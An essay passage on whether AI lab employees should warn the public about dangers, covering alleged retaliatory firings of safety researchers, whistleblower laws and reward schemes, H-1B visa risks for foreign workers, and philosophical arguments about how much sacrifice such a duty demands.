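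Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives the fullest account. The three had been urging AI companies not to adopt model designs that would hide a system's reasoning from the people monitoring it. After a news site published details of a new OpenAI model, the company's investigators suspected a leak through Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at a nonprofit, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The investigators found that some of them had set their messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

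All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt. Wang says the company told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked it to remove her access to that email nearly a year earlier. The three published a letter on 8 October, and Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests (NDTV, *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*). OpenAI replied the next day in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). It said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but it did not say what the breach was.

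Companies do have secrets worth protecting, and deleted messages make it hard for anyone to prove what the researchers shared. Korbak replied that disappearing messages are ordinary good practice in Silicon Valley. But a company that fires three of its most outspoken safety researchers at once, for a breach it will not describe, should expect colleagues to wonder whether speaking out was the reason. Korbak says some have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak had earlier posted that he was very happy to be allowed to say he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did.

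Two older or less documented claims follow the same pattern. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, and he says the company used a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to its board. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports a California lawsuit by a man who says xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and bias in its chatbot, Grok, though the lawsuit gives only his side until a court tests it.

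That makes six people who lost jobs at AI companies and have a plausible but unproven claim that their warnings were the reason. Nobody knows how many others raised similar concerns and kept their jobs. As a rough comparison, Wang wrote that 1,386 people had signed a petition asking the US government to slow the pace of frontier AI, and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all employees at the leading labs. If companies had routinely punished people for signing, the public would probably have heard. But signing a petition with a thousand colleagues is far safer than accusing one's employer of something specific.

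### Does the industry shut critics out?

Several well-known critics have done well since leaving. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, said publicly that it had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic the same month. Daniel Kokotajlo went on to run a research group that forecasts AI progress. Google fired Margaret Mitchell in 2021 after a dispute over AI ethics research, and she later joined Hugging Face. Timnit Gebru, who had left Google in the same dispute, founded her own institute with foundation funding. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025.

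These people are all well known, and the list is biased toward good outcomes, the opposite of the bias in lists of persecuted whistleblowers. It would omit a junior engineer who criticised her employer and then received six polite rejections. No study has followed a complete group of AI critics after they left, so the industry's blacklisting rate is unknown.

Competition for staff should make blacklisting harder, because a lab that refuses to hire a gifted critic leaves her to its rivals. Labs can offer large sums to recruit staff; Beri and Baker cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. An agreement among labs to shun critics would be hard to maintain, since each lab would gain by breaking it.

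But labs can shun someone without agreeing to, if each separately decides she is a risk. Anthropic may want to hire a critic who says that OpenAI is careless, because hiring her makes Anthropic look careful. But Jacob Coxon accused both companies of racing, and no leading lab gains much from hiring someone who thinks that all of them should slow down. The labs also wouldn't want an employee with a reputation for leaking, so the stated reason for the three October dismissals may harm the researchers' prospects more than their views do. The labs compete hardest for a few hundred elite researchers, and a policy adviser or a recruiter cannot count on the same competition for their work.

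The field is also small, and Beri and Baker describe it as tight-knit, so gossip about a difficult colleague travels quickly. Nonprofits that might hire a critic often depend on the labs for access to models, and a handful of donors fund many of them. However, METR, which needs OpenAI's cooperation to test its AI systems for dangerous abilities, hired Greenblatt even though OpenAI's investigators had named him as the suspected leaker.

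I suspect that a strong researcher who openly criticises one company, and takes no documents with her, will usually find good work elsewhere, though perhaps at a nonprofit's salary. The outlook is much worse for someone with common skills whose former employer has called her untrustworthy, since even if she is in the right, she may have no way to show it to the next employer.

### What the law gives back

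An employee who is dismissed for warning of a danger may recover some of her losses through the courts, depending on where she worked, what her job was and whom she told.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably covers a safety engineer but not an engineer on another team who sees the same alarming test result. The employee must also report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with power to investigate. If she sues, she has to show that her report contributed to the retaliation. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. She can win a court order against the retaliation and recover her legal fees.

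The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects more kinds of people. It covers contractors, job applicants, former staff and shareholders as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. Once a whistleblower shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the report did not cause the harm. She may also go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger to the public is imminent. But her report has to concern a breach of EU law, and few employees of the leading labs work in the EU. Google DeepMind's headquarters are in London, where British law applies instead.

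The pending federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect far more of the people who build AI systems. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an unofficial summary, anyone whose company retaliated could win back their job and double back pay. According to The Legal 500, the bill would also cover former employees and independent contractors, who would have six years to bring a claim. But Sayidali and colleagues say that only a later version, attached to the annual defence bill, covers contractors.

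Whether double back pay would cover an AI employee's losses depends on what counts as pay. If someone on OpenAI's 2024 package of $300,000 in salary and $500,000 in equity a year won her case after two years, she would receive $1.2 million if only salary counted, which is less than the newcomer's $2 million in unvested shares. If the court counted equity as well, she would receive $3.2 million. Courts also usually subtract what a dismissed worker has earned in the meantime, so someone who quickly finds another job may get very little, even if her new employer grants her far fewer shares.

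Congress has not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The Senate referred it to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee in May 2025. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support. In June 2026 Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill. In September Grassley tried to speed his own bill through by unanimous consent, which works only if no senator objects.

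Negotiators were still working on the defence bill at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If neither bill passes with the protections before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce them in the next one, when Democrats will control both chambers. The protections could survive the change of majority because senators from both parties back them, but a law passed in 2027 would probably not help the people OpenAI fired in 2026.

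### Where the protection runs out

Motive is the hardest part to prove, because a company almost never writes down that it fired someone for complaining. Sayidali and colleagues use Beiermeister's case to argue that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that this warns everyone still at the company. Rules like California's help, because she would need to show only that her complaint contributed to her dismissal. But SB 53 covers catastrophic dangers, and an argument about adult content is unlikely to qualify.

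The three researchers would have a different problem, because the contacts that got them into trouble were with a researcher at a nonprofit. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill, as its supporters describe it, protects disclosures to nonprofits. They say they disclosed nothing confidential. If a court believed them, they might still be able to argue that OpenAI had really punished them for raising concerns inside the company, which the law protects more strongly.

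Many employment contracts also require arbitration, in which a paid arbitrator decides disputes in private. Other employees usually never hear about the decision, so they can't easily learn from past cases how risky it is to speak out. The federal bill would bar companies from enforcing arbitration clauses against whistleblowers who signed them before the dispute arose. States have less room to do this because federal law favours arbitration.

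Waiting years for an outcome wears people down even when they win. Walter Tamosaitis, an engineer who raised safety concerns about a nuclear waste plant in Washington State, lost his place on the project in 2010 and settled for $4.1 million in 2015. The veteran could live on his vested shares for five years, but the newcomer has $100,000 and would be looking for work while her former employer argued in court that it had good reason to fire her.

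### Awards for tips

A few American programmes go beyond restoring a lost job and pay whistleblowers a share of what the government collects. When a tip leads to a large enough penalty, the Securities and Exchange Commission pays the whistleblower 10–30% of it. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and usually keep 15–25% of what it recovers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would pay no awards, as The Legal 500 notes.

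Awards do seem to encourage people to report wrongdoing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act often applies, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the law may not explain the whole gap. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments that also found rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing, and they recommend that an AI whistleblower office offer rewards.

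AI employees can already use these programmes in some cases. Since Anthropic listed its shares, a false statement to investors about how well it tests its models could be a matter for the SEC. A lab that lied to a government customer about safety might face a False Claims Act suit. Neither route helps an employee whose company has not lied but is about to release something dangerous.

The size of the award depends on the size of the penalty. To replace the newcomer's $2 million, a 30% share would require a penalty of about $6.7 million, and a 10% share would require $20 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so if California copied the SEC's percentages, one violation would earn her at most $300,000. She would also have to allow for the chance of getting nothing:

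expected award = chance of an award × share of the penalty × size of the penalty

With a 5% chance of an award and a 20% share of the penalty, the penalty would have to reach $200 million for her expected award to match the loss. In the 2024 financial year the SEC received about 24,980 tips and paid awards to 47 people. The ratio of those figures doesn't give the odds for a well-documented tip, because many tips are worthless and awards can take years to arrive. Even so, an expected award is not a sound basis for resigning.

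A programme that pays whistleblowers a share of penalties can reward late warnings about AI more than early ones, though the public needs the early ones. A warning that stops a dangerous release may prevent both the harm and the violation, which leaves no penalty to share. An employee who waits until people get hurt may get a share of a large one. A government that wanted early warnings would have to pay a fixed sum for information that an expert panel judges serious, whether or not a penalty follows.

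### Do rewards attract bad reports?

If a tip can be worth millions, some people will send in rumours, exaggerations or complaints driven by grudges. Most tips to the SEC's programme lead nowhere. Its critics say it has only 30 to 50 staff to sift them, which works out at between 500 and 830 tips per person a year.

Beri and Baker answer that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. If regulators regularly punished companies over false tips, companies would have little reason to be careful, because they would be fined anyway. If regulators can tell true tips from false ones, a false tip mainly wastes the time spent reading it. That seems right for fraud, where an investigator can check the accounts, but danger is harder to check. To assess a claim that a model can plan cyberattacks, a regulator needs experts and access to the model, and wrongly halting a release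 could cost a company a great deal.

Rewards might also spoil good motives. A person who would have spoken out of conscience may start to treat her warning as a transaction, or stay silent because others will assume that she wants the money. Beri and Baker report that experiments on this have had mixed results. In the cases they studied, at least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and 27% had some financial motive. Money might have been the only motive in just one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who correctly reported Bernard Madoff's enormous investment fraud. A report made for selfish reasons can still be true, and an investigator should care far more about the evidence than about why someone sent it.

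### Private money

Donors could pay for what the law does not cover. A gift to Kokotajlo was proposed, but OpenAI's reversal in 2024 made it unnecessary. Nonprofits such as the Signals Network offer whistleblowers legal and psychological help. But no private fund is publicly known to have replaced an AI employee's lost equity, and an employee cannot count on strangers to organise a gift after she resigns.

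A standing fund could work like insurance, with terms employees know in advance. It would replace part of what they lost but never leave them richer than if they had kept quiet, which would remove most of the temptation to invent a danger. The fund would still have to decide whether a company fired someone for her warning or for poor work, and someone who expected to lose her job anyway would have a reason to look for something alarming to report first. The fund could handle this by judging the warning on its merits and ignoring the company's motive.

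The fund's donors would also affect how people received the warning. If a group that wants AI development to stop pays a critic $2 million, the company will say the group bought her opinion. The fund would be easier to defend if its money came from several sources and its trustees had no say over what employees disclose.

### Whose duty comes first?

Compensating employees who lose equity for warning the public would cost little by the industry's standards. Suppose ten employees a year each lost $8.7 million, the average unvested gain on options at Anthropic this autumn. Replacing that would cost $87 million a year, about 0.12% of the $73 billion in option gains that Anthropic's staff had already vested. A company could prevent much of the loss at no expense by promising in a binding contract never to punish warnings, and a senator would give up very little by letting the bill pass.

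One could argue that they have the first duty, because they can easily remove the penalties for warning the public, while an employee who gives a warning may lose her career. She would then owe no warning until they have removed those penalties.

I think the first half of that is right, but the second half does not follow. Suppose a lifeguard has fallen asleep while a child is drowning, and a passer-by could wade in and save the child but would ruin his clothes. The lifeguard had the first duty to act, so he deserves the blame and should pay for the clothes. But the passer-by still has to save the child, because the child needs help just as much whoever was supposed to be watching.

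The philosopher Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that when people share a duty to do good, nobody should have to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their share. If legislators, companies and donors did theirs, an employee would sacrifice very little by warning the public. So on Murphy's principle, she is obliged to warn the public only when doing so requires little sacrifice, even if the others don't do their share.

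If two children are drowning and the only other passer-by walks away, Murphy's principle seems to let you save one and leave the other, since one was your share, a result hardly anyone accepts. The people an AI warning would protect include children and foreigners who cannot vote for Congress, and it seems wrong for them to lose that warning because senators failed to act.

I think it is better to ask how much an employee would lose by warning the public, whoever is to blame for the loss. If she would lose more than morality can require of anyone, she may stay silent, just as she could if the loss came from bad luck. If she would lose less than that, the failures of others do not release her from the duty to warn, though they do affect who may criticise her for staying silent. A company that threatened its staff has no standing to complain that nobody told it about a danger, and neither does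 a senator who blocked the bill, but a person injured by the danger does.

If every employee waits for protection before speaking out, it may not come until after the harm that a warning could have prevented. Sayidali and colleagues point out that American finance got its main whistleblower laws only after the collapse of the energy company Enron and the 2008 financial crisis. OpenAI dropped its threat to vested shares only after Kokotajlo had refused to sign and the press had found out.

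Each new protection reduces what employees must sacrifice to give a warning, and so makes silence harder to justify. A safety engineer in California who learns of a catastrophic danger can now report it to the attorney general with some legal protection, so the risks of talking to a newspaper don't excuse her silence. If the federal bill passes, many more employees will be in her position. Visa holders would gain the least, because a worker whom a court reinstates after two years may have had to leave the country long before.

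## Workers whose right to stay depends on their employer

The visa holder's H-1B lets one named employer hire him for one specialised job. If the company fires him, he loses his salary, and he, his spouse and his child have limited time to find another legal basis for staying in the United States.

### The first sixty days

Since 2017 a federal regulation has given these workers a grace period of up to 60 consecutive days, during which the government does not treat them as breaking the terms of their stay just because the job ended. The grace period also covers several other temporary work visas, including the O-1, for people of extraordinary ability, the L-1, for staff a multinational company transfers to its American office, and the TN, for Canadian and Mexican professionals. According to Mondaq's *DHS Proposes Eliminating The 60-Day Grace Period For Foreign Workers*, it applies to people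 who resign as well as those who lose their jobs, so an engineer who resigns on principle faces the same deadline as one who is fired.

Many people get a grace period of less than 60 days. A worker with 25 days left in their authorised stay gets only 25. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, notes that a worker can use the grace period only once for each approved petition. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can shorten or cancel it case by case. A trip abroad ends it immediately, according to Financial Express' *H-1B workers can stay in US even after getting fired*.

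The visa holder cannot work during the grace period. He needs a new employer to sponsor him by filing a petition with US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the DHS agency that decides these cases. Before filing, the employer must get the Labor Department to certify its promises about his pay and working conditions, which usually takes about seven business days. He therefore has roughly seven weeks to find a job.

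If a new employer files a petition in time, an H-1B worker can start as soon as USCIS receives it, and normally doesn't have to enter the annual lottery again. An O-1 holder has to wait for approval, though the new employer can pay to get a decision within about three weeks. An L-1 holder cannot take the visa to an unrelated company, so a researcher whom Google had moved from London to California on an L-1 would need a different visa to join Anthropic.

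USCIS's *Options for Nonimmigrant Workers Following Termination of Employment* (2025) lists other ways to stay, such as applying for visitor status. Many workers have used a visitor application as a stopgap because they can usually remain while it is pending. Mondaq's *Laid-Off H-1B Workers* reports that in recent cases USCIS has questioned more closely whether these applicants intend to visit. If USCIS denies the application, it may later approve a new employer's petition only on condition that the worker leaves the country and re-enters.

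### Spouse, child and green card

The visa holder's spouse and child have H-4 status, which depends on his. They get the same grace period and must leave when he does unless they have another right to stay. An H-4 spouse can usually work only after USCIS approves the worker's green-card petition, and that work permit also depends on his status, so one dismissal can end both incomes. If both partners have H-1Bs, they are much safer, because the one who loses a job can apply for H-4 status through the other.

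What happens to a pending green card depends on how far the application has progressed. For most sponsored workers, the employer first has to show the Labor Department that it could not find a qualified American for the job, and then file an immigrant petition with USCIS. The worker applies for permanent residence once a green card is available.

If the visa holder loses his job before USCIS approves the immigrant petition, a new employer has to start the process over. If USCIS has already approved it, he generally keeps his place in the queue, but the new employer still has to repeat the first two steps. Once his own application for permanent residence has been pending for 180 days, he can move to a similar job with another employer and keep the same application. He can also stay in the country while USCIS considers it.

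Two colleagues who joined on the same day can face very different losses because Congress limits each country's share of employment-based green cards, based on where workers were born. An engineer born in India often waits more than ten years for a green card, while a colleague born in France may wait two or three.

Some researchers can file an immigrant petition for themselves, without an employer's sponsorship. The two main routes are the EB-1A, for extraordinary ability, and the national interest waiver. A strong publication record helps with both, so they favour well-known scientists over junior engineers. An approved petition remains valid if the worker is fired, but it doesn't by itself let them stay in the country while they wait for a green card.

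### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, lawyers reported that DHS was sending some H-1B workers a Notice to Appear, which summons a person to immigration court for deportation proceedings, before their 60-day grace period ended. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Notices to Appear (NTAs) Being Issued to H-1B Visa Holders* (2025) records these reports and quotes the clause that lets DHS shorten the grace period. Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm's *Navigating the 60-Day Grace Period* cites a USCIS memo of 28 February 2025 that stopped exempting whole categories of people from such notices.

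The employer's paperwork seems to trigger some of the notices. A company that dismisses an H-1B worker must withdraw its petition to stop owing him wages. Fredrikson, an American law firm, says notices have followed such withdrawals even when a new employer had filed on time. Immigration judges often dismiss these cases, but by then the family has spent months unable to travel and afraid of deportation. *Notices to Appear (NTAs) Issued During the 60-Day Grace Period* (McCullough, 2026) describes the same practice a year later.

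Nobody has published the number of H-1B workers who received a notice during the grace period. The Times of India's *A 60-day grace period to remain in US after a layoff* (2025) reports about 1,840 notices a week, but that figure covers immigrants of every kind, so H-1B workers can't use it to work out their own odds of receiving one.

The government has also tried to make hiring new H-1B workers far more expensive. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new petitions, mainly for people outside the country, and in September 2026 he extended it for another year. A judge in Boston blocked it in June 2026 and one in California did so on 30 September, according to Reuters' *Second judge blocks Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B worker visas* (2026). The payment was still blocked on 4 December, according to Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm's *FY 2028 H-1B Cap Season* (2026).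 A separate proposal would add a $103,265 fee to petitions that count towards the annual H-1B limit, but it was not in force either.

Neither fee would normally apply to a worker who changes employers without leaving the United States. But if he had to leave and had no valid H-1B visa in his passport, a company that wanted him back could owe the $100,000 if the courts allowed the government to collect it. The National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* reports that DHS intends to collect the fee if it wins.

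The biggest change would come from a DHS proposal, published on 11 September 2026, to abolish the 60-day grace period. Workers and their families would be out of status the day after the job ended, unless they had another right to stay. Comments closed on 10 November. According to EB1A Experts (2026), a company that sells help with green-card petitions, DHS had published neither a final rule nor an effective date as of 25 November, so the 60 days still applied.

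DHS calls the change a return to its policy before 2017, and argues that people whose visas depend on a job should not keep their status once the job ends. It also says that abolishing the grace period would save work, because since October 2017 it has received more than 1.9 million filings in which the period might have mattered. In *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, Shen (2026) replies for the US Chamber of Commerce that DHS never says how many of these filings needed more than a first look. He adds that DHS created the grace period under the same legal power it now cites for removing it.

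DHS estimates that receiving a Notice to Appear costs each person $204 to $300 in time and transport, according to El Cronista's *Foreign workers who lose their jobs in the U.S*. The department acknowledges that workers may also lose income, but Shen complains that it mostly describes such losses without measuring them. A court might agree with him. On 16 November a federal judge set aside a DHS rule that would, among other things, have cut the grace period for foreign students from 60 days to 30, because the department had not properly weighed the rule's costs against its benefits (Jackson Lewis' *F-1 Student Visa Rules* (2026)). The government will probably appeal, and a ruling about students would not bind a court considering workers.

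### Working in Britain

Foreign staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters fall under British immigration rules. A company that sponsors someone on a Skilled Worker visa must tell the Home Office within ten working days of the job ending. The Home Office then normally shortens the worker's permission to stay to 60 days from the date of its decision, rather than from the last day of work. Because that decision can take weeks, a worker in Britain often has longer than one in the United States. However, the worker can't start a new sponsored job until the Home Office approves a new application, and the family's permission to stay depends on the worker's.

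Britain also has a Global Talent visa, which isn't tied to any employer. Leading researchers can qualify, and they can then resign, join a rival or work for themselves without needing a new sponsor. If they resign publicly over safety, they risk their salary and some shares but not their right to stay. The United States has no temporary visa quite like the Global Talent visa, since even an O-1 requires a petition from an employer or agent.

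### How many AI researchers this affects

No leading lab is known to publish the share of its staff on temporary visas. The best available figures show where researchers studied. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, tracked researchers with papers accepted at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, about 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, so well over half had earned it abroad.

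That is a poor estimate of how many employees hold visas. A researcher who took a first degree in Beijing in 2005 may now be an American citizen, and a foreigner who came at eighteen to study in California counts as American in the data. The sample mixes universities with companies, and it leaves out engineers, policy advisers and others who don't publish at NeurIPS. Outsiders can't tell whether the share of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees on temporary visas is closer to 10%, which would be 530 people, or 30%, which would be nearly 1,600.

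According to DHS data reported by El Cronista, 99% of the covered workers who lost or changed jobs between the 2021 and 2025 fiscal years had an H-1B. Top AI researchers may well hold O-1 visas more often than other workers, but a visa holder at an AI lab is still most likely to have an H-1B.

### A law that protects the wrong complaint

Congress foresaw that an employer might use an H-1B to keep a worker quiet. To hire an H-1B worker, a company must promise the Labor Department, among other things, that it will pay at least the going wage and won't worsen conditions for its other staff. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids the company to threaten, blacklist or dismiss anyone for disclosing what they reasonably believe is a breach of those rules. The Act protects disclosures to the employer or to "any other person", which makes it broader than most whistleblower laws.

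A worker has 12 months to complain to the Labor Department, which can order the company to make up for the harm. USCIS can also excuse a lapse in his status if he shows that the employer retaliated, so he has some chance of staying to take another job. The pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act would offer nothing of this kind.

The protection covers only violations of the visa programme's own rules. The law probably protects a visa holder who tells a reporter that his company underpays him by $20,000 a year. It doesn't apply if he says the company's model can plan an attack on a power grid, because the company made no promise about dangerous models when it sponsored him. California's SB 53 might help him win back his job, but it can't extend his stay, since states don't control immigration. Congress could close the gap by extending the existing rule to safety disclosures, which would cost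 the government very little.

### What money cannot replace

A donor could replace the newcomer's $2 million and pay for the visa holder's lawyer and moving costs, but could not get permission for the visa holder's family to stay.

The longer a visa holder's family has lived in the country, the more they would lose by leaving. A family that arrived last spring would lose a flat and a few friendships, but a daughter who started nursery in San Francisco and is now twelve would lose the only home she remembers. In *The Ethics of Immigration* (2013), the philosopher Joseph Carens argues that people who live in a country for years become members of its society, whatever their legal status, and that their moral claim to stay grows with time.

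For many visa holders, being forced to leave would be a disruption rather than a disaster, because an engineer from a leading AI lab can earn a good living in Toronto, Bangalore or London. But some would go back to a country that conscripts them, jails its critics or treats their marriage as a crime. Iranian citizens might also be unable to return to the United States, because the entry ban of June 2025 covers nearly all of them.

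The loss also falls on people who didn't choose it. The newcomer can give up her own shares, and nobody else has much standing to object, but the visa holder's daughter would lose her school, which isn't his to give up. Parents owe their children more than they owe strangers, and on most views that includes some protection from being uprooted. If so, the family's loss not only makes a warning harder for him but also gives him a separate reason not to speak, which he isn't free to set aside however brave he is.

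That reason has limits. Parents move their children abroad for a better salary, and few people think this wrongs the children. If he would move his daughter to Singapore for a 50% raise, he can't consistently say that moving her to prevent a serious attack would violate her rights. His spouse is an adult who can agree to the risk, and he can ask her without revealing company secrets. The attack would also harm other people's children, and his own daughter if the family lives in a city that loses power.

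### The odds that the family has to leave

He doesn't know that a warning will cost the family their home. For that to happen, he must first lose his job, and then no new sponsor must file in time:

chance of having to leave = chance of losing the job × chance that no sponsor files in time

The table reuses the invented chances of job loss from the earlier comparison of the veteran and the newcomer. It assumes that a new sponsor is somewhat harder to find after a public quarrel. The last column also assumes that DHS has abolished the grace period and that nine in ten such workers would then have to leave.

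| What the visa holder does | Chance of losing the job | Chance of no sponsor in 60 days | Chance of leaving now | Chance of leaving without a grace period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports confidentially to the government | 10% | 30% | 3% | 9% |
| Criticises the company in public and tries to stay | 50% | 40% | 20% | 45% |
| Resigns in public with no new job | 100% | 40% | 40% | 90% |

Abolishing the grace period would triple the risk of making a confidential report, but only to one in eleven. It would do more harm to public warnings. A worker who wants to warn the public could reduce his risk by moving to a new sponsor before speaking about his former employer, since a company can file for him while he still has his old job. But that takes time, and he would have to hide his reason for moving from the new employer, which might not want the publicity either.

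### Three verdicts on his silence

The visa holder's family never agreed to the risk, and the law gives him almost no protection. These are convincing reasons to excuse him from resigning publicly, where the odds of uprooting his family are 40%. They are much less convincing reasons to excuse him from making the confidential report, where the odds are 3%. People accept about that much risk when they join a start-up that may run out of money. A visa holder who has taken that risk for a larger grant of shares can hardly say it is too great when other people's safety depends on his report.

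If the danger to the public is modest, it seems more accurate to say that he is allowed to stay silent than that he has a duty to speak but shouldn't be blamed for failing to. Excusing him in that way fits a man who panics after his manager threatens him. It works badly as advice given beforehand, because he would have to choose between doing wrong and running a 40% risk of uprooting his daughter.

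In most cases, the visa holder still has a duty to act, but only at a risk he could reasonably accept. He might make an anonymous report, sign a letter with many colleagues or speak privately to someone who can raise the concern more safely. He then doesn't have to choose between warning the public openly and staying silent. This also answers the worry about his daughter, since lowering the risk to him lowers the risk to her.

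Safer ways of warning can fail. Suppose he reports the cyberattack test confidentially, the agency does nothing and the company plans to release the model on Monday. Only a public warning is left. If the release would likely cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, he has done enough and doesn't have to warn the public. If he has good evidence that it would kill thousands of people, it is hard to believe that a move to Toronto outweighs their lives, even counting his daughter's unhappiness. He ought to speak, and if he can't bring himself to do it, the excuse becomes the right defence.

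If he gets a green card two years later and the danger remains, he no longer has his main reason for staying silent and can't keep relying on it out of habit.

### A green card, or offers from three countries

An employee with a green card can lose her job without losing her right to live in the United States. She may still have some reason for caution, because she is not a citizen. In March 2025 immigration officers arrested Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident, over his part in campus protests, and the government tried to deport him. But his dispute was with the government, not an employer. A company that fires a green card holder has no visa petition to withdraw, so she risks much less than a colleague on a work visa.

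Another colleague holds an O-1 and has standing offers from labs in London, Paris and Toronto. On paper his status is as fragile as the visa holder's, but he would probably find an American sponsor within days, and if he didn't, he could choose where to go next. If he has no children, his loss would mostly be inconvenience. His immigration status is therefore a weak reason to stay silent, and someone who says only "I'm on a visa" leaves out the facts needed to judge that reason.

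The same logic makes the duty to warn depend partly on birthplace, which looks unfair. A Canadian on a TN visa who has to leave can often return within weeks by applying at the border with a new job offer, while an Indian colleague with the same evidence could lose a decade's progress towards a green card. But people commonly expect more of someone who would lose less by helping, as when a strong swimmer is expected to attempt a river rescue. The unfairness lies in the immigration rules that make the same act harm one engineer more than the other, and ignoring that difference would add to the Indian engineer's disadvantage.

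### Colleagues with secure status

If forty people saw the test result and ten of them hold temporary visas, those ten may reasonably stay in the background. Liam Murphy's fair-share principle might seem to imply that the other thirty don't then have to do more.

One good warning from any of the forty people may be enough, though, and the veteran would lose the same $3 million in unvested shares whether or not the visa holder also spoke. The visa holder's silence therefore doesn't increase the veteran's sacrifice, but it gives him less reason to assume that someone else will act.

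For a rough estimate, suppose each of the forty would speak with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The chance that nobody speaks is 0.95 to the power of 40, or about 13%. If the ten visa holders drop out, it rises to 21%. To bring it back to 13%, each of the remaining thirty would have to become only slightly more likely to speak, at 6.6%. On a team of five where three hold visas, each of the other two would have to go from 5% to 12% to make up for them. A small team with many visa holders therefore depends much more on the members who can speak without risking their right to stay.

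Citizens could fairly complain if foreign colleagues used their visas as a reason to avoid every risk. A visa holder who leaves the public warning to colleagues still owes them what he knows, including where the test records are and what he would tell an investigator who promised to keep his name secret. Otherwise the veteran employee who speaks out has to make an accusation he can't support.

In return, the veteran shouldn't name the visa holder as his source or press him to sign a public letter, and should be careful with details that only one person could have known. When the company asks who else was worried, he can refuse to answer. If he and the newcomer are the only citizens on the team, he has the better reason to go first, since he would still be rich afterwards.

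## How much sacrifice morality can require

The veteran may have a better reason than his colleagues to go first, but that does not show that he has to warn the public at all. Philosophers have argued since the early 1970s about how much a person must give up to help strangers, mostly with famine relief in mind. Some of their answers apply much better than others to public warnings.

### Two warnings and three losses

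Two invented cases make the answers easier to compare. In both, the safer ways of warning have failed, only a public warning is left, and an employee who gives it will certainly lose their job.

In the chatbot case, the company is about to release a medical chatbot whose advice will seriously injure 50 users. A public warning has a 2% chance of making the company fix it, so a warning prevents one serious injury on average. In the extinction case, an AI system might kill all 8 billion people alive, and a warning would cut the chance of that by one in a million, which saves 8,000 lives on average. Real employees will rarely have figures this precise.

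On the log-wealth scale used earlier, where each halving of wealth counts as a loss of 0.69 points, the veteran loses 0.47 points and the newcomer 3.04. The visa holder loses as much money as the newcomer and also faces a 40% chance that his family must leave the country. If leaving would be as bad as losing 5 points, that risk adds 2 points to his expected loss, for a total of 5.04. Suppose a lasting injury to one user counts as 10 points and a death as 50. Then the warning prevents 10 points of harm on average in the chatbot case and 400,000 in the extinction case.

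These weights are guesses, and people who think health and money cannot be measured on the same scale will dislike them. But anyone who believes an employee's losses can sometimes justify her silence has to compare the two somehow.

### Singer's two principles

*Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) proposes two principles. Under the strong principle, we ought to prevent something bad whenever we can do so "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance". Under the moderate principle, we ought to prevent something very bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Both principles require you to wade into a pond to save a drowning child, because muddy clothes are not morally significant.

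Singer thinks the strong principle is correct, and it seems to require people to give until another gift would hurt them as much as it helped the recipient. Under this principle, all three employees would have to speak in both cases, even the visa holder, because his loss is about half as bad as the injury he would prevent on average.

The strong principle's weakest point is that the pond case gives it little support. Thomas Hurka points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that, to show that people must make enormous sacrifices, the argument would have to start from a case in which you clearly had to give up something like both your legs to save the child, and few people find that clear. Singer would reply that our sense of what is reasonable depends on what the people around us do. Where people call a rich man generous for giving 5% of his income, they will think it absurd to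 ask for half. That explains why the strong principle sounds extreme, but it doesn't show that it is true.

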